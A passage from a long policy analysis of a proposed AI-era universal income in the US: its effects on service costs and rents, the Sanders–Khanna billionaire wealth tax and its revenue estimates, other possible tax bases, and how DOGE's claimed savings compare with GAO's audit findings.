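Services are another large group whose prices might not fall. In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed that four musicians took as long to play a string quartet as they would have when it was written. Factories had become far more productive over the same period.

Suppose factory workers and musicians both earn $20 an hour, and a factory worker makes ten shirts an hour. Each shirt costs $2 in labor, and an hour of music from a quartet costs $80. Better machines then let the factory worker make 20 shirts an hour, and factory pay doubles to $40. A shirt still costs $2 in labor. The musicians' pay has to rise too, or they will leave for the factory, so an hour of music now costs $160. Its price has doubled relative to shirts, though the performance is the same. This is Baumol's cost disease, and it probably explains part of the gap between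 goods and medical services in the price index, along with cheap imports and the way Americans pay for health care.

Whether it would survive robots depends on wages and on which jobs robots can do. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), the cost of public services relative to private goods rises with

*A × W / R*

where *W* is the wage, *R* is the cost of using a machine and *A* is the machine's productivity. The ratio shows how expensive labor is compared with a machine doing the same work. Public services use more labor than private businesses do, so they become relatively dearer as machines improve. If AI takes over accounting but not nursing and wages hold up, the government would face a higher relative cost for hospitals while also paying for Musk's checks.

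The cost disease would end if robots could do nursing, because nursing would then get cheaper, as shirts would. It would also end if wages collapsed, as in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenarios, because nurses would have no better-paid jobs to leave for. Personal services are most likely to become relatively expensive after AI takes over office work but before robots can do physical work. Even then, former office workers looking for service jobs would hold pay down.

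The preference for human company that may preserve some jobs could also keep some prices high. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that live theater and handmade goods command a premium because nobody can scale them up, and that another person's undivided attention will command a similar one. That seems right for a famous actor, but if millions of people no longer have jobs, ordinary human company will be plentiful and may not cost much.

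### Housing in the price index

Housing is a large enough part of household spending that its prices visibly affect the average. It makes up 44.0 percent of the US consumer price index, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). Shelter alone accounts for 35.2 percent of the index, including 7.7 percent for tenants' rent and 25.9 percent for "owners' equivalent rent," an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. The rest of housing is mostly utilities and furnishings.

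If the cost of shelter rose 10 percent, all other prices would have to fall by an average of 5.4 percent to keep the index unchanged. If the cost of shelter doubled, they would have to fall by an average of 54 percent.

The consumer price index doesn't directly include the price of buying a home, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a house as an investment rather than something people consume. The checks could therefore raise home prices beyond what many people can afford, with little immediate effect on measured inflation.

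### Whether cash payments raise rents

No rich country has ever paid everyone a large income, so the evidence is indirect. The closest comparison is probably *Fiscal Stimulus Payments, Housing Demand, and House Price Inflation* (Lin, 2025), which covers the pandemic checks and the expanded child tax credit. Lin found that house prices rose by an extra 1 to 2 percent between 2019 and 2021 in US metropolitan areas where the share of households eligible for $8,000 was 10 percentage points higher.

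The pattern holds among cities in the same state and after adjusting for remote work, and differences in housing supply don't explain it. Lin thinks the checks helped people make down payments. A typical buyer put down about 8 percent on a $266,000 home, or $21,000, so $8,000 would cover more than a third of the down payment. Extending the estimate to a country where everyone qualifies would imply house prices 10 to 20 percent higher, but differences between cities are a poor basis for predicting a national effect. Lin's results also concern purchase prices, which can rise much faster than rents.

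Minimum-wage increases provide better evidence on rents. In *From Workplace to Residence*, Borg, Gentile Passaro and Hermo (2022) compared ZIP codes whose residents worked in places with different minimum wages. When the minimum wage where residents worked rose 10 percent, rents where they lived rose about 0.7 percent. In their simulations, landlords received roughly 10 cents of each extra dollar of income. If that held for a $3,000 monthly check, landlords would get about $300. A permanent payment to everyone could have a larger effect, since a higher minimum wage raises the incomes of only some of the people competing for homes.

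Landlords probably capture more of a payment when tenants can only spend it on housing. *How do changes in housing voucher design affect rent and neighborhood quality* finds that more generous vouchers across a metropolitan area mostly raised rents, while tenants got homes of about the same quality. Recipients of cash can spend it on other things. In a US trial of $1,000 monthly payments, OpenResearch's *Housing Access and Retention* finds that recipients spent an average of $52 more a month on rent than the comparison group. The trial can't show how paying everyone would affect market rents, because most of the recipients' neighbors got nothing.

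Studies of general prices are more reassuring but less informative about housing. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found minimal inflation after more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya each received about $1,000, a total worth over 15 percent of the local economy. Local businesses could meet the extra demand by selling more, which owners of city land can't do.

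*Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) reviews similar trials in poorer countries, most of which found little or no effect on prices. In one exception, in the Philippines, eggs became 6 to 8 percent more expensive in villages where nearly every household qualified. Jones and Marinescu's own study of Alaska's annual dividend to residents was inconclusive because they couldn't find a good match for the state's unusual inflation in the early 1980s.

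The effect on rents also depends on how the checks are funded. Widerquist argues in *Will Basic Income Cause Rent to Increase?* that a tax-funded basic income would raise rents where people gain overall and lower them where people pay more in tax than they receive. Landlords would capture some, but not all, of the benefit. The predicted fall in rents doesn't apply to checks funded with new money, because nobody's income falls.

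### More building, cheaper construction and less commuting

The best reply to Earle and Rai is that the stock of homes isn't fixed. If robots make construction cheap, higher rents will encourage more of it, and taller buildings can put more homes on the same land.

How much house prices fall depends on how much of the price is land. Suppose a $400,000 house consists of $250,000 of construction and $150,000 of land. If robots cut construction costs by 80 percent and the land price doesn't change, the house would cost $200,000. In an expensive city where land accounts for $320,000 of the same price, the house would cost $336,000. Where zoning prevents more building, the saving may disappear, because developers who can build more cheaply will bid more for the few lots available.

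Cheap construction would help most in places that allow building. Shoag and Romem (2025) find in *Regulation and Rents* that certain housing regulations raise rents on average, particularly for lower-income tenants. The apartment industry published their report and would benefit from looser rules, but Widerquist, who has no such interest, also wants zoning that allows denser neighborhoods.

He recommends taxing the value of land itself. The Henry George School of Social Science accepts Musk's reasoning for goods whose supply can expand, but not for land, and notes that George defended a dividend to citizens paid out of rising land values. A land value tax wouldn't create more good locations, but the public would receive part of what people pay for them.

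People who live on the checks could also move somewhere cheaper, since they would no longer need to live near a job. A uniform national payment would give them a strong reason to leave expensive areas, because $3,000 buys much more in a small Ohio city than in Manhattan.

Evidence from the pandemic supports only part of this argument. As people began working from home, rents in the centers of the largest cities fell relative to suburban rents. But *Housing Demand and Remote Work* (Mondragon and Wieland, 2022) attributes more than half of the national rise in house prices from late 2019 to late 2021 to remote work, because people who spend all day at home want more space. Many people also choose where to live for reasons unrelated to work, such as family, good schools or the coast, and would keep competing for those places after they stopped commuting.

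## Who would pay, and the proposed billionaire tax

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, replied to Musk's April post the same day. Common Dreams quotes him asking whether Musk was "willing to pay a modest trillionaire and billionaire tax" so that working families could get checks. Khanna suggested starting with the $3,000 checks that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed for families with incomes under $150,000.

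Sanders later asked Musk how he planned to fund the income while refusing to support a 5 percent tax on his own $817 billion fortune, according to BeInCrypto's *Bernie Sanders Questions Elon Musk on Universal High Income*.

Musk does not appear to have answered either man. In June he responded to an interview Khanna had given by writing that it was "time to sue this liar," but Common Dreams reports that their dispute was about cuts to foreign aid. He came closest to answering in July, when Zanny Minton Beddoes asked him much the same question.

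### Musk's answers on tax

Minton Beddoes of The Economist asked Musk whether he should pay more tax to fund transfer programs. Musk said he already paid a lot and had set the record for the most tax ever paid by one person. He had said at the time that he would pay more than $11 billion for 2021. He guessed that he would end up paying "many trillions in tax" and said he didn't mind, but that taxation would become "somewhat irrelevant" in the future he expects, where money no longer matters.

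He explained this large share by saying that he pays about 45 percent in federal and California tax on his stock options and expects the government to take about another 45 percent when he dies, leaving about a quarter. Two cuts of 45 percent would leave 30 percent. At those rates, he would have to accumulate about $2.9 trillion to pay even $2 trillion in tax. That is about four times the $696 billion that Forbes estimated he was worth in late July.

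Timing is a bigger problem, because much of the tax Musk says he is happy to pay would fall due after 2036, by which time he expects money to have stopped mattering. He is 55, so any tax on his estate is probably decades away.

The 45 percent rate also applies only to stock options, which the law taxes as pay. Musk owes nothing on the rising value of shares he already owns until he sells them. *The Billionaires Income Tax* (2025), from Senator Fetterman's office, describes how very rich people use this rule by buying assets, borrowing against them to live on, and leaving them to their heirs. No one owes income tax on the gain that accumulated before death, although the estate tax may still apply.

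The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says Musk suggested that large-scale redistribution may be needed. That goes further than his own statements on tax, in which he accepts a large bill under current law but not a new tax. In 2023 he argued against taxing billionaires, writing that even a 100 percent rate "barely makes a dent in the national debt."

### The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act

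Sanders and Khanna had announced their bill on 2 March 2026, six weeks before Musk's post. It would tax fortunes above $1 billion at 5 percent a year. According to *Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth*, from Senator Sanders's office, 938 Americans with a combined wealth of $8.2 trillion would pay it. Musk, then worth $833 billion, would have owed $42 billion.

Khanna introduced the House version the next day, and it went to four committees (U.S. Congress, *Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act*, 2026). Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

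The sponsors expect the tax to raise $4.4 trillion over ten years. Senator Sanders's office's *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* sets out how they would spend it:

| Use | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reversing cuts to Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act | $1,100 billion |
| A $3,000 payment per person in households making $150,000 or less | $959 billion |
| Building and preserving over 7 million affordable homes | $856 billion |
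| Limiting child care costs to 7 percent of a family's income | $700 billion |
| Home care for seniors and disabled people | $300 billion |
| Dental, vision and hearing coverage in Medicare | $290 billion |
| A $60,000 minimum salary for public school teachers | $152 billion |
| **Total** | **$4,357 billion** |

The bill also reserves 1 percent of the revenue, about $44 billion, for tax enforcement. Together with the bill's programs, this accounts for all of the $4.4 trillion, so a permanent universal payment would have to replace some of those programs.

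The bill would send each person a single $3,000 check, not the $3,000 a month that Peter Diamandis has discussed. A family of four would receive $12,000 in the first year and nothing after that. The checks alone would cost more than two years of revenue from the tax, so the government would have to borrow about $590 billion in the first year even if it put off everything else on the list.

The $959 billion cost may be somewhat too high. At $3,000 each, it would cover almost 320 million people, or 94 percent of US residents. *Taxing all 938 billionaires at 100% wouldn’t stop the $40 trillion national* (Gioino, August 2026) put the share who would qualify at roughly 74 percent, which implies a cost of about $755 billion.

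### What the tax could pay each person

The revenue estimate comes from Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at Berkeley who have long supported wealth taxes. Saez and Zucman (2026) start with the Forbes list of billionaires, whose total wealth on 1 January was $8,189 billion. They take 5 percent of that and subtract a tenth for evasion and avoidance:

*0.05 × $8,189 billion × 0.9 = $368.5 billion*

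The ten-year total of $4.4 trillion follows if this amount grows by about 4 percent a year. Saez and Zucman assume that billionaires' wealth would grow as fast as the economy once the tax was in place.

If nobody avoided the tax, it would raise about $410 billion in its first year. Divided among 340 million residents, that is about $1,200 each, or $100 a month. Saez and Zucman's allowance for avoidance would reduce that to $90 a month.

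The tax could therefore start a modest payment but not fund a high one. It would cover about 3 percent of the gross cost of paying everyone $3,000 a month. Even if the government confiscated all $8.2 trillion of billionaires' wealth and somehow sold it at full price, the money would last eight months. Musk's 2023 argument about the national debt applies even more strongly to his own proposal, since that wealth equals about a fifth of the debt but would not cover even one year of payments.

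The tax would cover almost half of the $784 billion net cost that Widerquist and Rossbach calculate for a smaller program, a basic income large enough to end official poverty.

The tax would also raise more if Musk is right about growth. If the economy became eleven times as large and billionaires' fortunes kept pace, it could pay everyone about $1,100 a month at today's prices. Those fortunes might well grow faster than the economy. Saez and Zucman find that the wealth of the richest 0.0002 percent of Americans grew by 6.5 percent a year after inflation from 1982 to 2025, while average family income grew by 1.2 percent. A yearly 5 percent tax would have slowed the growth of that wealth to about the same rate as income.

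### Avoidance and valuation

The 10 percent allowance for avoidance is the weakest part of the estimate. In *How Much Revenue Would Senator Sanders’ Wealth Tax Proposal Really Raise?*, Watson and Durante assume instead that each percentage point of tax shrinks taxable wealth by about 8 percent. A 5 percent tax would then shrink it by about a third, lowering the ten-year revenue to $3.3 trillion. They write for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes wealth taxes, but Senator Elizabeth Warren's presidential campaign used the same assumption in 2020 for its own wealth tax. Watson and Durante also cite the tax scholar Kyle Pomerleau, who expects about $2.3 trillion.

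They expect more avoidance mainly because a 5 percent wealth tax is much heavier than it sounds. If an investment earns 5 percent a year, the tax takes the whole return. A billionaire might reasonably decide to spend the money instead of investing it, which would permanently remove it from the tax base.

Saez and Zucman reply that there would be only about a thousand taxpayers, so the Internal Revenue Service could examine them closely. The bill would require audits of at least half of them every year, according to Congress Docket's summary, *Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act*. The tax would also cover assets that billionaires hold through many kinds of trusts or in their young children's names.

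That should make it hard to hide assets, but auditors can't easily determine what a private company or a painting is worth. The bill requires the Treasury to write valuation rules like those for the estate tax. In Fortune (2026), Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, says countries that repealed their wealth taxes had found them expensive to run, largely because of valuation and avoidance. Nearly all of those taxes raised 0.3 percent of GDP or less, while the Sanders tax would have to raise about 1.2 percent. Switzerland's wealth tax raises that much, according to Watson and Durante, but it has lower rates and applies to ordinary savers as well as the very rich.

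The largest fortunes are easier to value than the smaller ones. Musk's wealth is mostly shares in Tesla and SpaceX. Both companies are publicly traded, SpaceX since June, so anyone can look up the share prices.

Founders of private companies may be rich on paper but lack the cash to pay the tax. Khanna suggests that the government could lend it to them. *Billionaire Mark Cuban Blasts ‘Insane’ Ro Khanna Wealth Tax Proposal* (Marques, 2026) quotes the investor's objection that a founder would borrow from the state and immediately hand the money back as tax. The loan would still serve a purpose because the founder would have to repay it later. But until then it would raise no net cash for checks, and taxpayers would take the loss if the company failed.

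Reports also differ on what the 5 percent would apply to. Watson and Durante say a taxpayer worth more than $1 billion would owe it on the whole fortune, while the Congress Docket summary describes a tax on only the value above $1 billion. Someone with $1.01 billion would owe $50.5 million if the whole fortune were taxed and $500,000 if only the excess were. Taxing the whole fortune would give people near $1 billion a strong incentive to stay just under it. Before avoidance, it would raise $409 billion in the first year, compared with $363 billion from taxing only the excess.

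### Leaving the country

Moving abroad would not exempt billionaires from a federal wealth tax, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. They would have to give up their citizenship, and the bill would then charge them 60 percent of their taxable wealth.

An annual 5 percent tax takes about 18 years to leave a fortune 60 percent smaller than it would have been without the tax. Anyone who expected to keep their wealth for less than 18 years would therefore lose money by leaving. A 35-year-old founder might gain by leaving, but only if the tax wasn't repealed during those 18 years. Saez and Zucman's view that few would leave therefore seems right, although the exit tax does not deter people from leaving before they become billionaires.

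### The Constitution

The bill's legal prospects are poor. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population, and the Sixteenth Amendment exempts only taxes on income. If a wealth tax is a direct tax, it would be unworkable, because a state with 1 percent of the population would have to supply 1 percent of the revenue, or $3.7 billion, even if its only billionaire was worth $2 billion.

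Defenders of wealth taxes argue that the founders meant "direct taxes" to cover only taxes on land and taxes of a fixed amount per person. The Supreme Court explicitly left taxes on wealth undecided in *Moore v. United States* (2024), but four justices indicated that Congress can't tax a gain in value as income until the owner realizes it, for example by selling. Those justices would be unlikely to approve a tax that applies even without a gain. A court challenge could also delay the revenue for years, which would be a serious problem if the government had already mailed the checks.

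### Falling share prices

A wealth tax would also be an unsteady way to fund an income that people live on. Gioino (2026) reports in *Elon Musk said money doesn’t matter. Then he rolled out X Money* that Musk's fortune fell from $1.45 trillion in June to about $696 billion six weeks later, mainly because SpaceX shares lost half their value. At 5 percent, his tax would have been $72.5 billion at the peak and $35 billion at the end of July. The fall in his fortune alone would have cut the tax's national revenue by about 9 percent.

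AI shares fell again in the autumn. The Next Web reported that a sell-off on 5 November left the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, about 12 percent below its October record. If billionaires' wealth fell by the same percentage, the tax would raise about $44 billion less a year than Saez and Zucman expect.

The estimate could still hold despite the fall in share prices, because it uses prices from January and shares rose a great deal before they fell. Billionaires' wealth grew by 22 percent in 2025. The bill values each fortune on 31 December, so a whole year's revenue would depend on that day's prices. The government could smooth out the revenue by saving some of it in good years, or by taxing each fortune's average value over several years.

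One advantage of the tax for Musk's purpose is that its revenue should grow with the need for checks. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI companies, those companies' shares should rise. But investors may anticipate this shift, so share prices could soar years before the job losses and then crash just as the losses arrive.

### California's vote in November 2026

California voters rejected a similar tax, Proposition 40, on 3 November by 52.8 percent to 47.2 percent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). The measure would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to replace federal health funding. The health care workers' union that sponsored it expected it to raise $100 billion.

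Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The union plans to try again in 2028.

The vote is weak evidence about how a federal tax would fare. Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one, and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom and other prominent Democrats also opposed the measure. Their main argument was that billionaires would move to other states and California would lose their income tax. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that Brin and his co-founder Larry Page had begun cutting ties with California before the vote. But billionaires who moved to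 Texas or Florida would still owe a federal tax.

The result is still discouraging for Sanders and Khanna, because California is one of the most Democratic states and 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. Voters there did extend an existing tax increase on incomes above $371,000. Washington voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for high earners. Those campaigns were much cheaper, though, so it is hard to say whether voters prefer taxing income to taxing wealth or whether billionaires fought the California wealth tax harder.

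### Taxing more of the wealthy

Congress could raise more by starting the tax below $1 billion in wealth. Saez and Zucman also estimated the revenue from Warren's latest wealth tax, which would apply to about 260,000 families. The Tax Policy Center (2025) analyzed a much steeper tax of 5 percent on wealth above $50 million and 10 percent above $250 million. The table shows each ten-year estimate as an annual average per person, based on a population of 340 million.

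| Tax and source of estimate | Ten-year revenue | Monthly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Khanna's tax, Pomerleau | $2.3 trillion | $56 |
| Sanders and Khanna's tax, Watson and Durante | $3.3 trillion | $81 |
| Sanders and Khanna's tax, Saez and Zucman | $4.4 trillion | $108 |
| Warren's tax, Saez and Zucman | $6.2 trillion | $151 |
| 5 and 10 percent tax, Tax Policy Center | $6.8 trillion | $166 |

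Even the steepest of these taxes would pay for less than 6 percent of a $3,000 monthly check. The Tax Policy Center expects revenue from that tax to fall from $730 billion in 2026 to $597 billion in 2029 before rising again. A payment funded only by the tax would have to shrink by 18 percent over those three years or draw on another source.

### Other things to tax

Mass unemployment would also reduce existing tax revenue. Payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and part of Medicare, bring in about a third of federal revenue, and most income tax also comes from wages. If AI cut total wages in half, payroll tax revenue alone would fall by roughly $900 billion a year, more than twice what the billionaire tax is supposed to raise. Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings, PolitiFact reports. Removing that limit would barely affect Musk, because most of his wealth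 comes from shares, not wages.

Taxing capital income is the obvious replacement, since profits would grow as wages shrank. The proposal from Fetterman's office is one version, which would tax billionaires' gains even if they hadn't sold their assets. If a $100 billion fortune grew to $110 billion, taxing the gain at the current top federal rate of 23.8 percent would raise $2.4 billion, while a 5 percent wealth tax would raise $5.5 billion. If the fortune fell to $90 billion, the tax on gains would raise nothing, while the wealth tax would still raise $4.5 billion. Revenue from the tax on gains would therefore be even less steady, but the tax has a stronger legal argument because Congress may tax income.

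Heavier taxes on capital could also slow investment. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages hold up during automation only if companies build machines fast enough, so a tax that discouraged building them could make wages collapse sooner.

A tax on consumption would raise far more than a tax on billionaires. Americans consume roughly $21 trillion a year. If a 10 percent tax covered all of it and people didn't cut back, it would raise $2.1 trillion, enough to pay everyone about $515 a month. Someone who spends $30,000 a year would pay $3,000 in tax and receive about $6,200. In practice, governments exempt a lot of consumption, including most health care and the value of living in one's own home, so the tax would raise much less. Paying everyone $3,000 a month would take a rate of nearly 60 percent, even without exemptions.

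A consumption tax would also do more than a wealth tax to prevent the checks from causing inflation, because it would make people buy less, while billionaires could pay a wealth tax out of savings. But it would raise the prices shoppers pay, which would hurt poorer people more because they spend a larger share of their income. They would still gain overall if everyone got the same check.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood examine this choice in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* and find that consumption could become the main tax base once AI displaces labor. But they argue that if autonomous AI systems eventually use a growing share of what the economy produces, for example to build more of themselves, a tax on what people consume would miss that share. Governments would then have to tax the systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less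 to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people care about the future.

A tax on **land** is the hardest to avoid, because owners can't move land or produce less of it. It would also capture some of the higher rents that the checks might cause. But a federal land tax is the clearest example of a direct tax, so Congress would have to divide it among the states by population. States and cities could adopt one more easily, but Musk wants the federal government to send the checks. A land tax would also leave most of his own fortune untaxed, because it is in shares.

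A tax on **computing** would be closer to the source of the new income, because in Restrepo's model nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power. The tax could also raise wages a little. In the earlier example, a tax that doubled the price of computing would let a person charge a dollar for a lesson plan instead of 50 cents.

But the tax would make everything that AI produces more expensive, including medical research and cheap goods for people living on the checks. It would also encourage companies to run their models in other countries. Musk wants to put data centers in orbit, so Congress would need to write the tax to cover those too.

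## The contrast with Musk's spending cuts at DOGE

Musk spent the first months of 2025 trying to shrink the federal government as leader of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created on his first day back in office. Less than a year after leaving DOGE, Musk proposed what could be the largest federal payment ever. Paying everyone even $1,000 a month would cost more than twice as much as Social Security. At $3,000 a month, the yearly cost would be six times the $2 trillion Musk once promised to save.

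Barrington writes that Musk's call for a universal high income, after his spending cuts at DOGE, "sounds like a complete reversal" but is "more complicated than that." Musk was predicting a universal income years before DOGE existed, so he did not simply change his mind after leaving. It is harder to say whether supporting a universal income is consistent with cutting federal spending.

### What DOGE cut

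Musk set the $2 trillion target, more than a quarter of federal spending, during the 2024 campaign and later halved it. Alex Nowrasteh and Krit Chanwong of the libertarian Cato Institute (2025) note that the goal eventually fell to $150 billion. *Elon Musk eviscerates Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (Lake 2025) reports that Musk left after 130 days and put the savings at $160 billion. That is 8 percent of the original target and would fund checks of $3,000 a month for everyone for less than five days.

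DOGE had a much larger effect on the federal workforce. The Cato Institute finds that federal employment fell by 9 percent, or 271,000 jobs, in under ten months, the fastest drop since the demobilizations after the Second World War and the Korean War. OPB's *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration’s agenda* (2025) gives the government's figure of about 317,000 departures by the end of 2025, which is probably higher because it leaves out new hires. The administration effectively eliminated the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most foreign aid, along with the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and much of the Education Department. Agencies later rehired hundreds of the workers they had fired.

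Federal spending rose despite the cuts. Reason's *After All Those DOGE Cuts, Federal Spending Still Increased by $300 Billion* (2025) reports that the government spent $7.01 trillion in the year to September 2025, about $300 billion more than the year before. Spending rose by another $386 billion in fiscal 2026. Debt service accounted for $144 billion of that second increase, according to BNN Bloomberg's figures. All other spending grew by about 4 percent, slightly faster than prices.

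Spending might have grown faster without DOGE, so these totals don't prove that it saved nothing, but they do show how little of the budget it could reach. Most federal money goes to programs such as Social Security and Medicare, where the law determines eligibility and benefits, so firing staff barely changes the cost. If each of the 271,000 lost jobs had cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, eliminating them would save about $41 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of spending.

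### What the auditors could not verify

DOGE listed its claimed savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. By July 2026, the page showed a total of $215 billion, including $110 billion from canceled contracts, grants and leases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined only the $110 billion.

According to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), DOGE claimed $49.2 billion in savings from 15,887 grants. For 13,553 of those grants, or 85 percent, GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated the savings. They accounted for 96 percent of the claimed dollars. Barrington's summary overstates this finding, saying that GAO found the savings unverifiable for 96 percent of the grants it examined.

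DOGE said it calculated the savings from a grant by subtracting the money already committed from the grant's total value, but the government's public spending database doesn't list a total value for grants. GAO tried three other formulas and could reproduce DOGE's figures for only 2,334 grants. GAO says it can't tell from the data whether the reported savings are too high or too low. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

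The evidence on contracts is more damaging. DOGE listed every contract behind its $61 billion in claimed savings as terminated, but contracts accounting for $27.4 billion of that total had no termination on record. The true figure may be slightly lower, because staff cuts at USAID left several thousand canceled contracts without an updated record. The largest clear error was a claimed saving of $1.7 billion on computer support for military hospitals and clinics. Defense officials had talked DOGE out of canceling that contract, and nobody reduced it.

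Even DOGE's stated formula can overstate savings. A contract's total value is the most the government could spend if it used every option. If an agency has committed $40 million under a contract worth up to $100 million, canceling it counts as a $60 million saving, even if the agency never meant to spend the rest. The formula also leaves out the cost of settling with the contractor.

DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings from an Air Force contract for modernizing computer networks. The Air Force had lowered the contract's ceiling by $3.75 billion, but the contract is still running and officials can raise the ceiling again. DOGE also claimed $28 million in savings from reducing a financial management contract, but the Air Force then gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract for the same work.

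GAO examined 21 Defense and health contracts and found that agencies had taken back $77.8 million in committed funds. DOGE had claimed $5.7 billion in savings on two of them. About $50 million of the recovered money came from a Covid testing contract for which DOGE claimed no savings, so its errors went in both directions. The sample is too small to represent all of DOGE's contracts, so the audit can't establish the true total. But it would be a mistake to treat the $160 billion Musk claims as money the government has available.

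### The DOGE dividend

Musk had supported one kind of federal check while he was still cutting spending at DOGE. In February 2025, Trump said his administration was considering giving 20 percent of DOGE's savings to Americans and using another 20 percent to pay down debt. Musk had already backed the idea and called it a "dividend," according to *Trump backs Musk proposal to return billions of dollars in DOGE savings* (Hetzner, 2025).

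The proposal would have paid each taxpaying household up to $5,000, but only if DOGE saved the full $2 trillion. A fifth of that, $400 billion, would have been enough for 80 million households. The table shows what the same households would have received if DOGE had saved less.

| Savings | Amount for checks | Check per household |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion (original target) | $400 billion | $5,000 |
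| $1 trillion (reduced target) | $200 billion | $2,500 |
| $215 billion (DOGE's claim, July 2026) | $43 billion | $538 |
| $160 billion (Musk's claim, 2025) | $32 billion | $400 |
| $55 billion (DOGE's claim, February 2025) | $11 billion | $138 |

Congress never enacted the dividend. The smaller checks would also have required real savings. Lowering the ceiling on a contract doesn't produce cash to mail out, and the government was running a deficit of almost $1.8 trillion. Hetzner says the dividend would not have increased the debt because savings would pay for it. That is true compared with making no cuts, but the government could instead have used the savings to borrow less.

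The dividend makes Musk's April 2026 post less surprising, but it would have been a one-time reward to taxpayers for a smaller government. A universal high income would make the government responsible for most people's living costs and would have to reach people who pay no income tax.

### Cutting now and paying later

Musk's concern about the national debt seems sincere. In June 2025 he called Trump's main tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination" and said it would raise the annual deficit to $2.5 trillion. His criticism helped end his alliance with the president.

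He has also answered a similar charge of inconsistency. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, Musk was asked why he had pushed for cuts at DOGE if AI was going to make the economy grow so fast. He said he was worried about waste and fraud, and wanted to slow the growth of the debt to allow time to build AI and robots. Without them, he said, the country was certain to fail, as Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*.

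This defense is coherent because the 2025 cuts and the future checks both follow from Musk's rule about inflation. The rule favors cutting spending while money is growing faster than output, as he told Kamath it still was in November 2025, and allows the government to create money for checks in a much richer future, once output is growing faster than money.

The size of the economy matters even more. Today, paying everyone $3,000 a month would cost 38 percent of GDP. If output were eleven times as large, as in Musk's example of 1,000 percent growth, the same payment at today's prices would cost about 3.5 percent of GDP. This year's federal deficit is about 6 percent of GDP. So a person could reasonably call the present deficit reckless and those future payments affordable.

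Wanting to cut agencies is also compatible with wanting to give people cash. Milton Friedman, for example, favored a guaranteed minimum income partly because he wanted it to replace other welfare programs.

The defense is much weaker as an account of what DOGE achieved. Even by Musk's own figure of $160 billion in savings, DOGE gained very little time for AI, if that was the goal. The government borrowed $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, so those savings would cover about one month of borrowing.

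Musk now seems to agree that the cuts could not have done much. In an October 2026 podcast interview about the debt, he told his biographer Walter Isaacson, "We're not gonna solve it by trying to save our way there." In *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, Allen (2026) takes this as an admission that DOGE was a flop.

Musk's regrets are mostly about his own role. In July he told The Economist, "I got carried away, frankly." *Elon Musk Admits He Made a Huge Mistake With DOGE* (Tangermann, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he "got a little too involved in politics." He told Isaacson that he should have stayed in the background, made DOGE last only a month or two and returned to AI sooner. He doesn't say in these remarks that any particular cut was wrong.

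### Whether AI would fix the debt

Musk's defense also depends on AI solving the debt problem, which is less certain than he suggests. He expects deflation, and falling prices make existing debts harder to repay. Pringle quotes his answer from the Kamath interview, that interest rates would then go to zero and the debt would be "a smaller problem than it is."

The government spent $1.36 trillion on debt service in fiscal 2026. At zero interest, that cost would gradually disappear as new bonds replaced old ones, but the government would still run a deficit of about $630 billion if nothing else changed. The savings would therefore leave nothing for checks, which would need new money or much higher tax revenue from a larger economy.

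If the Fed bought bonds to fund the checks, the official debt would also rise. In today's economy, checks of $3,000 a month would add $12.2 trillion to the debt in the first year, almost five times the $2.5 trillion deficit that Musk warned about when he criticized Congress in 2025.

### When the government should switch

The case for cutting now and paying later needs a date or a test for when "later" begins, and Musk has given neither. He guessed to Kamath that output would outgrow the money supply within three years, which would mean by the end of 2028. But the checks could meet his condition for avoiding inflation and remain expensive long afterward. If output grew 27 percent a year, almost eight years would pass before $3,000 checks at today's prices cost a smaller share of GDP than the current deficit does.

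Congress could write his rule into law and start the payments once output had grown faster than M2 for a year. The government already publishes both figures. That condition had not been met by late 2026, because M2 was growing at 5.9 percent a year and output was growing more slowly.

The test would also have given a false alarm in 2023, when M2 shrank by about 2 percent and output grew by about 3 percent. The checks would have started even though consumer prices rose by more than 3 percent that year and the growth had almost nothing to do with robots. A better test would also measure inflation directly and require the growth to last for several years, but people who lost their jobs early would then wait longer for help.

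It is also unclear who would decide. Musk told Isaacson that almost "no one in authority in the government" really wants to reduce spending. If he is right, elected officials would be tempted to announce abundance too early, and to keep the checks the same size if it failed to arrive. His view is a good argument for giving the decision to an independent body such as the Fed, but he has not proposed that.

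### Support that ended before a replacement existed

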